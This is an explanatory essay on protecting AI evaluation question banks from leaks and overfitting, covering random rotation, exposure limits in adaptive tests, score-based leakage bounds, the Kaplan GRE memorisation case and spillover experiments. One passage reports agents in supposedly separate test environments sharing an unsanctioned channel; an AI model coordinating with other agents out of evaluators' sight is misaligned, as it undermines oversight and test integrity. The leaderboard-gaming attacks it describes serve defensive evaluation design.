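These figures come from subtracting one run's score from the other's, which doesn't give the smallest standard error. With 250 kept items and a correlation of 0.8, using only the kept items would reduce the standard error from 2.21 to 1.79. Giving the kept items five sixths of the weight and the others one sixth would reduce it to 1.62.

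If the evaluator also adjusts the scores with reference models, it must calculate the correlation from the adjusted scores. Andersson and colleagues tested a shortcut that calculated the correlation from raw answers but the variances from adjusted ones. With seven-eighths overlap, the shortcut understated the variance of the change in employment by about 21%.

Keeping items from the first run means the second run exposes fewer new ones, but the comparison is fair only if nobody has trained on the kept items in between. Suppose the second run uses 250 kept items and 250 new ones, and a developer has trained on the kept items, which raises the new version's score on them from 70% to 85% without any real improvement. A simple comparison of the two runs would show a false gain of 7.5 points, and the more precise weighting would show 12.5. The evaluator can compare the new version's scores on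 kept and new items, but with this many items, the gap has to exceed about eight points to be distinguishable from chance.

A safer method is to draw a new subset and give it to both versions at the same time. If their item scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error is again 1.23 points, and the developer has had no chance to train on the items. This works only while the provider still offers the old version unchanged. After that, the evaluator has to rely on kept items or reference models.

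## Can the most informative questions be used without wearing them out?

Item response theory can help choose items as well as score them. Once an evaluator has a rough idea of a model's ability, very easy and very hard items add little information, because the evaluator can guess the result in advance. The most useful items are those the model has about an even chance of solving. Choosing them makes a run much shorter, but models of similar strength then get the same items again and again.

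Fisher information measures how much an item narrows down an ability estimate. If each item has a difficulty and a discrimination a, its information is

a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items asked. An item with a discrimination of 1 contributes 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.02 when p is 98%. To reach a standard error of 0.3, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3, the evaluator would need 45 items that the model has a 50% chance of solving, or 567 that it has a 98% chance of solving. If the even-chance items had a discrimination of 2, a dozen would be enough.

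### How an adaptive test picks its items

An adaptive test starts with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and gives an item of about that difficulty. Suppose all items have a discrimination of 1, and the test program assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A correct answer raises the most likely ability to 0.4, so the program next gives an item with a difficulty near 0.4. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to about 0.07. The program keeps choosing the most informative item left until it has given a fixed number of items or the standard error is small enough.

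Every test therefore starts with the same item, and the first answer determines which of two items comes second. The Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006), which documents the adaptive version of the American military's entrance exam, warns that this makes the sequence predictable and overexposes the early items.

### Adaptive and random subsets of equal size

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compared adaptive subsets with random ones on six public benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 training snapshots of each of six other models. To see whether a short test measured a real skill, they compared each snapshot's rank on it with the snapshot's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. The table shows the average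 distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

| Items | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptively chosen items did almost as well as 500 random items scored as a percentage. But much of the gain came from the scoring method, which also works with random items. At 500 items, the length of a run in the running example, adaptive selection improved the ranking by only 0.1 over random items with the same scoring. However, its scores fluctuated less than half as much between neighbouring snapshots as scores from 500 random items.

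Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. Random subsets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive subsets. When an item's answer key is wrong, strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely picks it. An evaluator can get most of this benefit without adaptive testing by removing such items from the bank beforehand. Li and colleagues did this before their tests, dropping every item whose results correlated below 0.1 with models' total scores.

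Hofmann and colleagues designed their selection rule to save computing rather than to keep questions secret, and it does not limit how often an item appears. They also report that items none of the 102 models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the program could not rank them by difficulty, so the researchers recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly. Until the evaluator does so, the leading models from every company would be tested largely on the same few hard items.

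### One good subset for every model

Other methods choose one small subset to represent the whole benchmark and give it to every model. The best known is tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method that uses clustering to pick about 100 items per benchmark. BestRand, the newer method that uses probe models to screen random subsets, also reuses the subset it selects. When Ling and colleagues ran tests with 10% of a text benchmark, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 3.3 points, slightly worse than random draws. A random subset would have to be about a third larger to match BestRand.

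These methods save money, but they use a fixed subset, so anyone who has seen the subset has seen the whole test. The rest of the benchmark adds no protection, however large it is. An evaluator could instead repeat the BestRand search before each run with a new random pool. This would spread exposure almost as evenly as a simple random draw, but the evaluator would have to run the probe models each time.

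### Limiting how often an item appears

The simplest way to reduce repetition in an adaptive test is to choose at random among the few most informative items. Early versions of the military exam used a rule known as 5-4-3-2-1. The computer picked the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four, and so on, until from the fifth item onwards it always picked the most informative one. This makes the first few items less predictable, but most of the items given still come from the same small group.

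In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a stricter method for the same exam. It separates selecting an item from administering it. Each item has a probability K, and when the computer selects the item, the test taker gets it only with that probability. The Defense Manpower Data Center sets out how to find K for every item:

1. The evaluator chooses a ceiling r, the highest acceptable exposure rate.
2. A program ranks the items by information at many levels of ability (37 in the military exam).
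3. It sets K to 1 for every item.
4. It simulates the test on a large group of imaginary people (1,900 in the military exam). Each time it selects an item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than K, the simulated person gets the item. If not, the program sets the item aside for the rest of that person's test and tries the next most informative one.
5. It calculates the share of people for whom it selected each item, S, and the share who actually got the item.
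6. If S is above r, the item's new K is r/S. Otherwise K is 1.
7. If too few items have a K of 1 to fill a whole test, the program raises the highest values to 1 until there are enough, so that nobody runs out of questions.
8. It repeats steps 4 to 7 until the highest exposure rate settles close to r.

For example, if the ceiling is 20% and the computer selects an item for 80% of people, K becomes 0.25, and 20% of people get the item. The simulation has to be repeated because holding back the most frequently selected items makes the computer select the next-best ones more often. On the arithmetic test, with a ceiling of one third, the exposure rate of the most used item fell from 100% to 56%, then to 40% and 37%. After that it stayed between 34% and 37%, slightly above the ceiling.

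The ceiling is therefore only approximate. In *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection*, Huebner (2012) simulated a pass/fail test with a ceiling of 20% and found that 23% of the items exceeded it, although the most exposed item reached only about 23% exposure. The values of K also depend on the other items in the bank, so an AI evaluator who replaces 265 items after every run would have to recalculate them each time.

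Huebner also tested a rule that needs no simulation and blocks any item whose exposure rate so far is above the ceiling. This suits large exams, but with few runs it creates a pattern. If the ceiling is 20%, an item used in the first run has an exposure rate of 100% after that run, 50% after the second and 20% after the fifth, so it becomes available again for the sixth. A popular item would return every fifth run, and a provider could prepare for it. Huebner suggests adding randomness to the selection to break up such patterns.

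### What a ceiling achieves in simulations

Chen and colleagues report a simulation that used 360 mathematics items from the ACT, an American college admission test. Each of 7,000 simulated people took a 20-item test.

| How the computer chose items | Average overlap | Items never used |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative item | 30% | 61% |
| Most informative item, with a set mix of topics | 26% | 63% |
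| The same, with a Sympson-Hetter ceiling of 20% | 10% | 22% |
| At random | 6% | 0% |

Without a ceiling, well over half the bank went unused, so most of the work of writing it was wasted. Setting the mix of topics helped little. The ceiling removed most of the excess overlap, but more than a fifth of the items still went unused.

Adding items doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also report a simulation from a 1998 dissertation by Chang, with 30-item tests and a ceiling of 10%, which includes the comparison of 360 and 720 items mentioned earlier:

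| Method | Average overlap, 360 items | Average overlap, 720 items |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 37% | 34% |
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 36% | 34% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 10% | 10% |
| Separate ceilings by ability | 9% | 6% |
| Minimum, from random selection | 8% | 4% |

The 5-4-3-2-1 rule made almost no difference. With or without it, at least one pair of people received identical tests. Sympson-Hetter reduced overlap a lot, but doubling the bank brought no further improvement. Only the method that set separate ceilings by ability made good use of the extra items.

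Separate ceilings matter because an overall exposure rate can hide heavy use within one group. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (Kelly, 1999) cites a simulation in which a very difficult item appeared in 20% of all tests but in nearly 100% of tests taken by the most able people. Most models that companies and governments want tested are strong, so an AI evaluator who set only an overall ceiling could easily miss the same kind of overuse.

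Exposure limits designed for human exams are also too high for AI evaluations, because a provider sees every run of its models. If an item has a 20% chance of appearing in each run, a provider that sees 12 runs has a 93% chance of seeing the item. Lowering that chance to 50% requires a limit of about 5.6% per run. A 41-item test would then need a bank with at least 730 items that are informative about strong models, however many other items the bank contained.

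### Overlap between adaptive tests of language models

Li and colleagues measured overlap for ATLAS, their adaptive testing system for language models. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative. It stops when the standard error falls to a set level, but always gives at least 30 items and at most 500. The table shows the results for the strictest level, 0.1, and compares them with the overlap that random draws of the same average length would give.

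| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Items per test | Overlap with random draws | Overlap with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,306 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 1,045 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| ARC (science questions) | 839 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

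Across all the levels Li and colleagues tried, overlap ranged from 11% to 24%. They call this modest, which is fair compared with the 100% overlap of a fixed subset, but it is about twice the random minimum on ARC and 15 times the minimum on HellaSwag, the largest bank. The models they tested ranged from near-random guessers to capable systems. Two leading models would probably share more items, because their ability estimates would be closer.

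They also report average exposure rates below 12%, but this is not good evidence of security. The average over a whole bank always equals the test length divided by the bank size (n/N), however unevenly items are selected. For HellaSwag that is 0.7%, but the reported figure is 3.9%, probably because it leaves out items that no model received. If so, the tests used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items.

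A provider that logged 12 of these HellaSwag tests would have fewer than 500 items, less than a tenth of the bank. But if its models were as varied as those in the study, it could recognize up to about three quarters of the next test, compared with about 8% for random draws of the same length. The familiar items in these tests would also tend to have a large effect on the result, because item response theory gives more weight to items with high discrimination.

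### What a ceiling costs in precision

A ceiling's effect on precision depends on how many good substitutes the bank contains. The Defense Manpower Data Center found that a ceiling of one third reduced precision very slightly on the arithmetic test. On the reading test, the loss was more noticeable for people of average ability. People of very high or very low ability showed no loss of precision, and sometimes a small gain.

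In Huebner's simulation, lowering the Sympson-Hetter ceiling from 25% to 15% reduced the share of correct pass/fail decisions from 89% to 88% and lengthened the average test from 47.0 to 48.3 items. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003), which appears to be the published version of Chang's dissertation, found a "clear and logical trade-off" between exposure control and precision. Setting separate ceilings for different ability levels looked the most promising of the five methods it compared, though none was best in every respect.

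Giving up adaptive selection altogether is a bigger sacrifice, but how big depends on whether the evaluator wants an ability estimate or a percentage score. On HellaSwag, ATLAS estimated ability with an average error of 0.16 from 41 items, compared with 0.24 for 100 random items. For percentage scores, its advantage was smaller and less consistent. The average error on HellaSwag was 2.0 points with ATLAS and 2.4 with 100 random items, but on GSM8K it was 3.9 with 70 items chosen by ATLAS and 2.6 with 100 random items. An adaptive test has to predict the percentage from the estimated ability, so any flaw in the item response model adds to the error.

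In the running example, the evaluator can run 500 items and wants a percentage, so a random draw from a well-checked bank is the better choice. Adaptive selection is more attractive for agent tasks, because each one can take hours to run, but agent benchmarks often have only a hundred or so tasks, and small banks leave little room to vary the test. When Li and colleagues applied ATLAS to 77 college chemistry questions at the strictest level, every model received all 77.

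## How much can a developer learn from the scores alone?

A developer can fit a model to the test by submitting many versions and keeping what scores well. This is possible even if the evaluator runs every model on its own computers, so that the developer never sees an item and gets only one score per run.

### How a fixed test leaks through its scores

Take a hidden test of five yes-or-no questions that never change. The developer submits four programs that know nothing. Each answers by coin flip, but always gives the same answer to the same question. The evaluator's records might look like this:

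| Program | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 3 |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |

The developer sees only the last column. It drops D and builds a program that answers each question by majority vote of A, B and C. This program scores four out of five, but on new questions it would still be right only half the time.

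The trick works better with more submissions. With 100 questions and 200 programs that answer by coin flip, about 92 programs score above half, averaging 54%. Their majority vote scores about 80% on the hidden test. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that the gain grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this unless the steps are coarser than about 1/√n, which is 4.5 points for 500 items. Kaggle, the machine-learning competition platform, rounded to 0.001 points.

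Repeated scores on a private test can give developers enough feedback to risk overfitting, which means fitting a model to the test's particular questions. By 2024, developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC Prize tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organizers acknowledged the risk.

Ordinary development seems to do much less damage than a deliberate attack. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. It also notes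 that no study has isolated the effect when every model in a comparison is tuned on the test set, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

### Two defences from 2015

Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because developers respond only to clear improvements. Their Ladder method applies the same principle to the leaderboard, publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeating the previous best. One version uses a margin of one standard error of the difference between the two models, which is about 1.8 points for 500 items if both models score around 70% and their item scores correlate at 0.6. With that margin, if the best score so far is 70%, a developer whose model scores 71% sees 70% again.

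This defeats the coin-flip attack because few programs set records. On average, at most about six of the 200 programs above would set one, and the developer would learn nothing useful about the rest. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which requires the developer to have a practice set of the same kind as the hidden one. If a model does about equally well on both sets, the developer receives only a confirmation. If the results differ, the developer receives the hidden-set score with random noise added. The number of checks this allows grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

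Both methods were designed for a hidden set that stays the same. A rotating evaluation can rely on the draw itself.

### Why a random draw protects the bank

Suppose the developer tries the coin-flip attack with 20 submissions. On a fixed set of 500 yes-or-no questions, the combined program scores about 54.5%. If the evaluator instead draws a new 500 from a bank of 5,000 for each run, each score reflects only a tenth of the bank, so the combined program would average about 50.5% in the next run. Reaching 54.5% would take around 2,000 submissions.

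Beyond that one attack, Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves a limit for every strategy, including those where each submission depends on all earlier scores. The theorem concerns subsampling queries, in which the evaluator draws w items at random without replacement, applies some function to them, and reports the result, which must be one of |Y| possible values. In each run of our example, w is 500 and the function counts the model's correct answers, so |Y| is 501 because the count can be anything from 0 to 500.

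After T such queries, the answers still represent all questions of the same kind, with high probability, as long as the bank size N is at least of the order of

w × √(T × |Y|)

If the evaluator used fresh items for every query, it would need w × T of them. For 10,000 queries that each use one item and have two possible answers, that is 10,000 items, while the square-root formula gives 141 times an unspecified constant. Earlier impossibility results show that no method can improve on this square-root growth in general.

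The randomness of the draw protects the bank. Suppose the evaluator picks one of the 5,000 items at random and reports only whether the model got it right. For the model in the running example, the answer is "right" 70% of the time. Removing one item from the bank would change that to 69.994% or 70.014%, and a developer would need more than ten million such answers to notice. Since the answers hardly depend on whether any particular item is in the bank, the developer can't use them to tailor a model to the bank. Blanc's full proof uses the same idea but removes a random half of the bank instead of one item.

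Earlier methods added artificial noise to each score. An evaluator who uses subsampling doesn't need to, because subsampling already makes the scores noisy, and the evaluator has accepted that loss of precision.

Some randomness seems essential. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after a number of queries roughly proportional to the size of the data set. Randomized methods can handle a number of queries that is roughly the square of that size. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, pseudorandom numbers are enough, so an evaluator can safely draw items with an ordinary cryptographic generator and a secret seed.

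### What 20 runs can reveal

Blanc also bounds how much the answers reveal about the bank:

information leaked ≤ 4 × (sum of w × (|Y| − 1) over all queries) / N

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit, or 0.69 nats.

To apply the bound to the running example, first suppose that the evaluator draws each run's 500 items with replacement. Each draw is then an independent vote, right or wrong. Twenty runs make 10,000 votes with w = 1 and |Y| = 2, so the leak is at most 4 × 10,000 / 5,000 = 8 nats, or about 11.5 bits. The developer sees only the average of each run's votes, which can't reveal more than the votes do.

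A standard inequality converts this into score points. If the developer learns at most I nats, its final model will score, on average, at most √(I/2N) higher on the bank than on all questions of the same kind. For 8 nats, the limit is 2.8 points.

If the evaluator draws the 500 items without replacement and treats each run as one query with 501 possible scores, the bound becomes 4 × 20 × 500 × 500 / 5,000 = 4,000 nats. This would allow an inflation of 63 points, which makes the bound useless for a model that already scores 70%. The bound is also far above the most information that 20 scores can carry, which is 20 × ln 501, or about 124 nats. Dwork and colleagues similarly argue that a short output can reveal only a little about the data because it has few possible values.

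The bounds of 8 and 4,000 differ so much because the second has to cover every function of 500 items with 501 possible results. The result of such a function could encode details of particular items. The general theorem doesn't take into account that an average can't do this. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer submits 20 unrelated models without adapting them, a direct calculation gives a leak of about one nat with either way of drawing the items. The bound of 4,000 is therefore of little use for judging the danger of reporting an ordinary percentage.

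An evaluator who wants the proven 8-nat bound can put each item back before the next pick. A run of 500 picks would then contain about 476 different items, and the standard error would rise from 1.94 to 2.05 points, which seems acceptable in exchange for the bound. For one-item queries, Blanc also proves a stronger guarantee, in which the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially. The proof doesn't yet extend to queries that use several items at once, unless the evaluator sorts the items into fixed groups beforehand.

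### Reporting coarser scores

If the evaluator draws without replacement, it can lower the proven limit by reporting fewer possible results. The table gives the limits for 20 runs of 500 items. The last column uses the lower of the two limits on the leak.

| Reported for each run | Possible values | Blanc's bound | Most the reports can carry | Largest average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 8 nats | 14 nats | 2.8 points |
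| One of four grades | 4 | 24 | 28 | 4.9 |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 160 | 61 | 7.8 |
| Exact score | 501 | 4,000 | 124 | 11.1 |

A pass-or-fail result has the same bound as 500 independent votes, but it can't show which of two passing models is better. For an ordinary percentage, drawing with replacement gives the same protection and still allows that comparison. Coarse results are more useful when the scoring is complicated, for example when a run produces one overall grade that isn't an average over items.

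Detailed results are riskier. If each run covers ten topics with 50 items each and the evaluator reports all ten topic scores, 20 runs can reveal up to 786 nats of information, compared with up to 124 if the evaluator reports only the overall score.

Allouah and Duchi tested how much such detail helps an attacker. They built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of two language models according to a fixed random rule. They then combined the successful routers by majority vote, much like the coin-flip programs. One leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it was a new record. The other showed its score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one.

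Allouah and Duchi measured how often the combined router beat all genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Across four language-model benchmarks, this happened in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores. On one of them, HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most evaluators would allow, and the paper leaves open how often the problem arises in normal development. Still, the result weakens the argument that developers are safe if they respond only to new records, because a test with many tasks has many kinds of record.

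An evaluator can also design the questions to help detect overfitting. *CapBencher*, a 2026 method, gives each question several equally correct answers and accepts only one of them, chosen at random. With two correct answers per question, a model that hasn't been fitted to the answer key can expect at most 50%, so a score clearly above that suggests overfitting. This check is less sensitive for weaker models. A model that can solve 70% of the questions would score about 35%, so overfitting could add ten points without raising the score above 50%.

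### Where the guarantee stops

Every run whose score the developer can see counts toward the bound in Blanc's theorem. On a public leaderboard, that includes other companies' runs. If ten developers each take 20 runs and all the scores are public, the bound for independent votes rises from 8 to 80 nats, and the largest average inflation rises from 2.8 to 8.9 points. Keeping each developer's scores private prevents this increase, as long as the developers don't share them.

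The theorem also assumes that the items in the bank are independent. Blanc gives the extreme case of a data set whose entries are all 1 or all 0, with equal probability, so an answer based on one item reveals the whole set. Source groups cause a milder version of the problem. If the 5,000 items came from 500 unrelated templates with ten versions each, the evaluator would have to use a bank size of 500. The bound for 20 runs would then be 80 nats, with an inflation of up to 28 points. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result for correlated data. Under natural conditions, even a randomized method can then answer only about as many queries as there are data points, instead of the square of that number.

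Finally, each run must return a short result, and the items must stay hidden. A list showing which of the 500 answers were right has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so Blanc's bound on the leak becomes meaningless. If the list also identifies the items, the developer can compare an item's marks across runs to work out which changes to the model helped. A transcript reveals even more because it contains the questions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a provider that reads the items in its logs, however coarse the published score is.

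## Does rotation still help when observers pool what they saw or generalise from it?

In the running example, a provider that reads its logs gets only a tenth of the bank from one run. Observers can get around that limit by pooling the items they saw, or by training a model on those items so that it also improves on the rest. A test-preparation company demonstrated pooling on a major American exam in 1994.

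### The Kaplan case

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admission test for American graduate schools. In November 1993 its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced an adaptive computer version that people could take on almost any day. ETS relied on adaptive selection to give everyone a different exam. The fullest account is the federal judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997).

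ETS told a New York State Senate committee in May 1994 that it used many pools of questions at once, but it used a single pool until the end of September and then replaced it with a second. A year before the launch, two of its test developers had worried that a group of people might each memorize part of the pool and combine their knowledge, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*. The article draws on court documents and comes from FairTest, a group critical of standardized tests.

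Kaplan, the test-preparation company, pooled its employees' memories of GRE questions. Jose Ferreira, who ran its GRE courses, and three colleagues took the test in August 1994. Three more employees took it between late October and mid-November and came back with many of the same questions. Kaplan then sent another 15 from different parts of the country. Of these 22 people, 18 saw the second pool, and Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions from their memories. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) gave the number of employees as 20 and reported that each took the test once and that together they collected 70% to 80% of its questions.

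Random selection would have given a similar result. If 200 questions were 75% of the pool, the pool held about 270. Eighteen people given random draws could have recovered that share if each remembered only about 20 questions, or 7% of the pool. In the running example, a provider with complete logs would see 85% of a bank almost 19 times as large after 18 runs.

The real tests overlapped more than randomly drawn tests would have. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, testified that the Kaplan employees' tests overlapped heavily, and that one or two good memorizers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. The 200 questions were therefore probably the most common ones, and would have made up a larger share of a later candidate's test than of the pool.

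Kaplan had reasons to make the test look weak. Motz wrote that a trial could find that the company was behind in preparing courses for adaptive tests and wanted to buy time by discrediting the GRE. Ferreira told reporters that there had been no organized plan, which is hard to reconcile with sending employees around the country to memorize questions. So the 70% to 80% figure may be too high. But ETS changed the test in response to the list of 200 questions it received.

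ETS suspended the computer version for the last week of December 1994 and offered it on fewer days until August 1995. From January, it rotated several pools of questions and developed new ones faster. It also studied how easily people could memorize questions and how much advance knowledge would raise their scores. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that ETS planned to add hundreds of questions, although its spokesman insisted there was "no chance" students could have cheated by memorizing earlier ones.

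ETS also sued Kaplan. Motz rejected its claims of fraud, breach of contract and unauthorized computer access, but left the copyright claim for trial. The companies settled in January 1998. Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and to stop memorizing and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

More pools would have made Kaplan's work much harder. If ETS had assigned the 18 employees at random to ten separate pools of 270 questions each, the same effort would have recovered about an eighth of all the questions. But ten pools would require ten times as many questions, and the selection program would have to use them fairly evenly. *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (Wainer, 2000) argues that a larger pool alone cannot solve the problem, because using questions less often doesn't improve security proportionally.

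### Pooling on a larger scale

In August 2002, more than seven years after ETS began rotating its pools, it suspended the computer-based GRE again, this time in China, Taiwan and South Korea. In an announcement carried by the Chinese education network CERNET (2002), ETS cited security breaches and said that paper tests would return. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, test takers had posted current and past questions on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. Anyone could then study questions that hundreds of other people had remembered.

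ETS compared score changes in about 40 countries and found a significant rise only in these places. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that the average score had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. According to Government Technology, only verbal scores rose. A general improvement in education would be unlikely to raise verbal scores alone, so the websites are the most likely explanation.

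*A D-Minus for Computer Exams* (2002) says that verbal scores in these regions rose each time ETS introduced a new pool of questions, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between countries. If leaks were driving the scores, scores should fall when a new pool arrives and climb again as people post its questions. The claim may be a compressed description of that pattern, or it may be wrong.

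A cloud company that hosts models from several developers could pool test questions by combining the logs of all their runs. Agents can pool information too. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that agents in supposedly separate test environments had shared an unsanctioned channel.

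If 12 agents in the running example worked at the same time on different subsets and could exchange files, each would have access to about 72% of the bank. Giving them all the same subset would limit the exposure to 500 items, but they could then share answers, so the evaluator has to stop them from exchanging files.

### Gains on items nobody saw

Pooling still leaves some items unseen, but exposure to other items in the same bank can improve a model's score on them. This effect, called spillover, can occur because items in a bank often share a format, wording style and solution method. The higher score is deserved if the model has learned a skill it can use elsewhere, but misleading if the improvement is limited to that bank.

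In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, on half the items of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, one of the benchmarks they used, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, the model scored 66% before this training. Afterwards it scored 88% on the items it had trained on and 87% on the ones it had never seen.

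The size of this effect varied a lot. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half. When the model trained on rewritten versions instead, scores rose by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Rewrites may teach the method better because the model can't rely on the exact wording.

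Some of the improvement may be real learning. The training examples included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. The MuSR gain didn't carry over to TrueDetective, a related test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on that test before and after training, so it might not have shown a modest gain in reasoning.

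In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 rewritten MuSR items into a training set of 10,000 examples, with four rewrites for each item in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained without the rewrites. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the version without rewrites got worse during training. Exact copies of the seen items gave Olmo 3 almost no advantage on unseen items, but helped the two Qwen models about as much as rewrites did.

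These results are a problem for rotation because the training sets were small. The large MuSR gain came from training on 125 items, while one run in the running example exposes 500. If spillover depends on the number of items a developer has rather than the share of the bank those items make up, the first run could give the developer most of the benefit, and a larger bank would help little. The experiments always used half of each benchmark, so they don't show whether the number or the share matters.

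### A small effect across a whole bank

*CleanScore* offers weaker evidence of spillover from a more carefully controlled experiment. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, used 120 arithmetic questions, each with a public wording and private rewrites that kept the same numbers and answer. They trained two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four different mixtures:

- unrelated instructions
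- arithmetic practice that contained none of the 120 questions
- the same practice plus the public wording of a random 60 questions
- the same practice plus rewrites of those 60

Each mixture had 1,200 examples. They repeated every training run with ten random seeds, for 40 runs per model. They then measured how much better each model did on the public wording than on the rewrites, averaged over all 120 questions. This difference measures the advantage from familiar wording, not the change in total accuracy.

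| Model | Extra advantage from training on the public wording | 95% interval | Seeds with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 points | −1.8 to 10.4 | 7 of 10 |

The comparison is with arithmetic practice alone. Qwen was the model the researchers originally chose for the test, but its interval includes zero, so chance could explain its result.

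The advantage wasn't concentrated on the 60 questions in the training data. In Qwen models trained on the public wording, it was 1.8 points larger on those questions than on the other 60, while in SmolLM2 models it was 0.5 points smaller. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the models had picked up the public style of the whole bank. That is plausible, but the effects are small and the paper gives no intervals for the 1.8-point and 0.5-point differences.

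Their later experiments show that training on leaked items can also lower accuracy on the remaining items. They trained somewhat larger models on 100 of 200 arithmetic questions. In their first runs, accuracy on the other 100 fell by nine points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 34 for OLMo-2-1B. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer who wanted a high score would notice such a drop and train more gently.

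### When there is nothing to generalize

Spillover requires items to have something in common, which *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removes by design. Each of its 2,048 tasks contained a small database query or Python program with one value missing. The prompt listed four possible values, and a private registry determined which was correct. Nothing in the task indicated the answer, so a model that hadn't seen the registry could only guess.

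Singh divided the tasks into halves A and B and trained two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, one on the registry entries for A and the other on those for B. For every task, one copy of each model had therefore been trained on the answer and the other hadn't. Singh did this for both databases and Python.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Every copy's accuracy on the half it hadn't seen stayed within half a point of the 25% expected from guessing. Singh trained each copy only once, so the size of the gains might differ in another training run. The lack of improvement on the unseen half is less surprising, since learning one arbitrary answer doesn't help a model predict the next.

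Most question banks fall between *LeakScale* and MuSR. Knowing the answer to one obscure historical question rarely helps with another, but solving a hundred logic puzzles from the same generator may well help with the next hundred. Rotation therefore protects a bank better when it contains many unrelated kinds of question.

An evaluator can use the same split to measure spillover in a bank before relying on it. They would train two copies of an open-weight model on their own computers, one on each half of the bank, and a third copy on unrelated material. If each of the first two copies also beat the third on the half it hadn't seen, the bank would be prone to spillover. Comparing the copies on an outside test of the same skill would then help show how much of the improvement was genuine.

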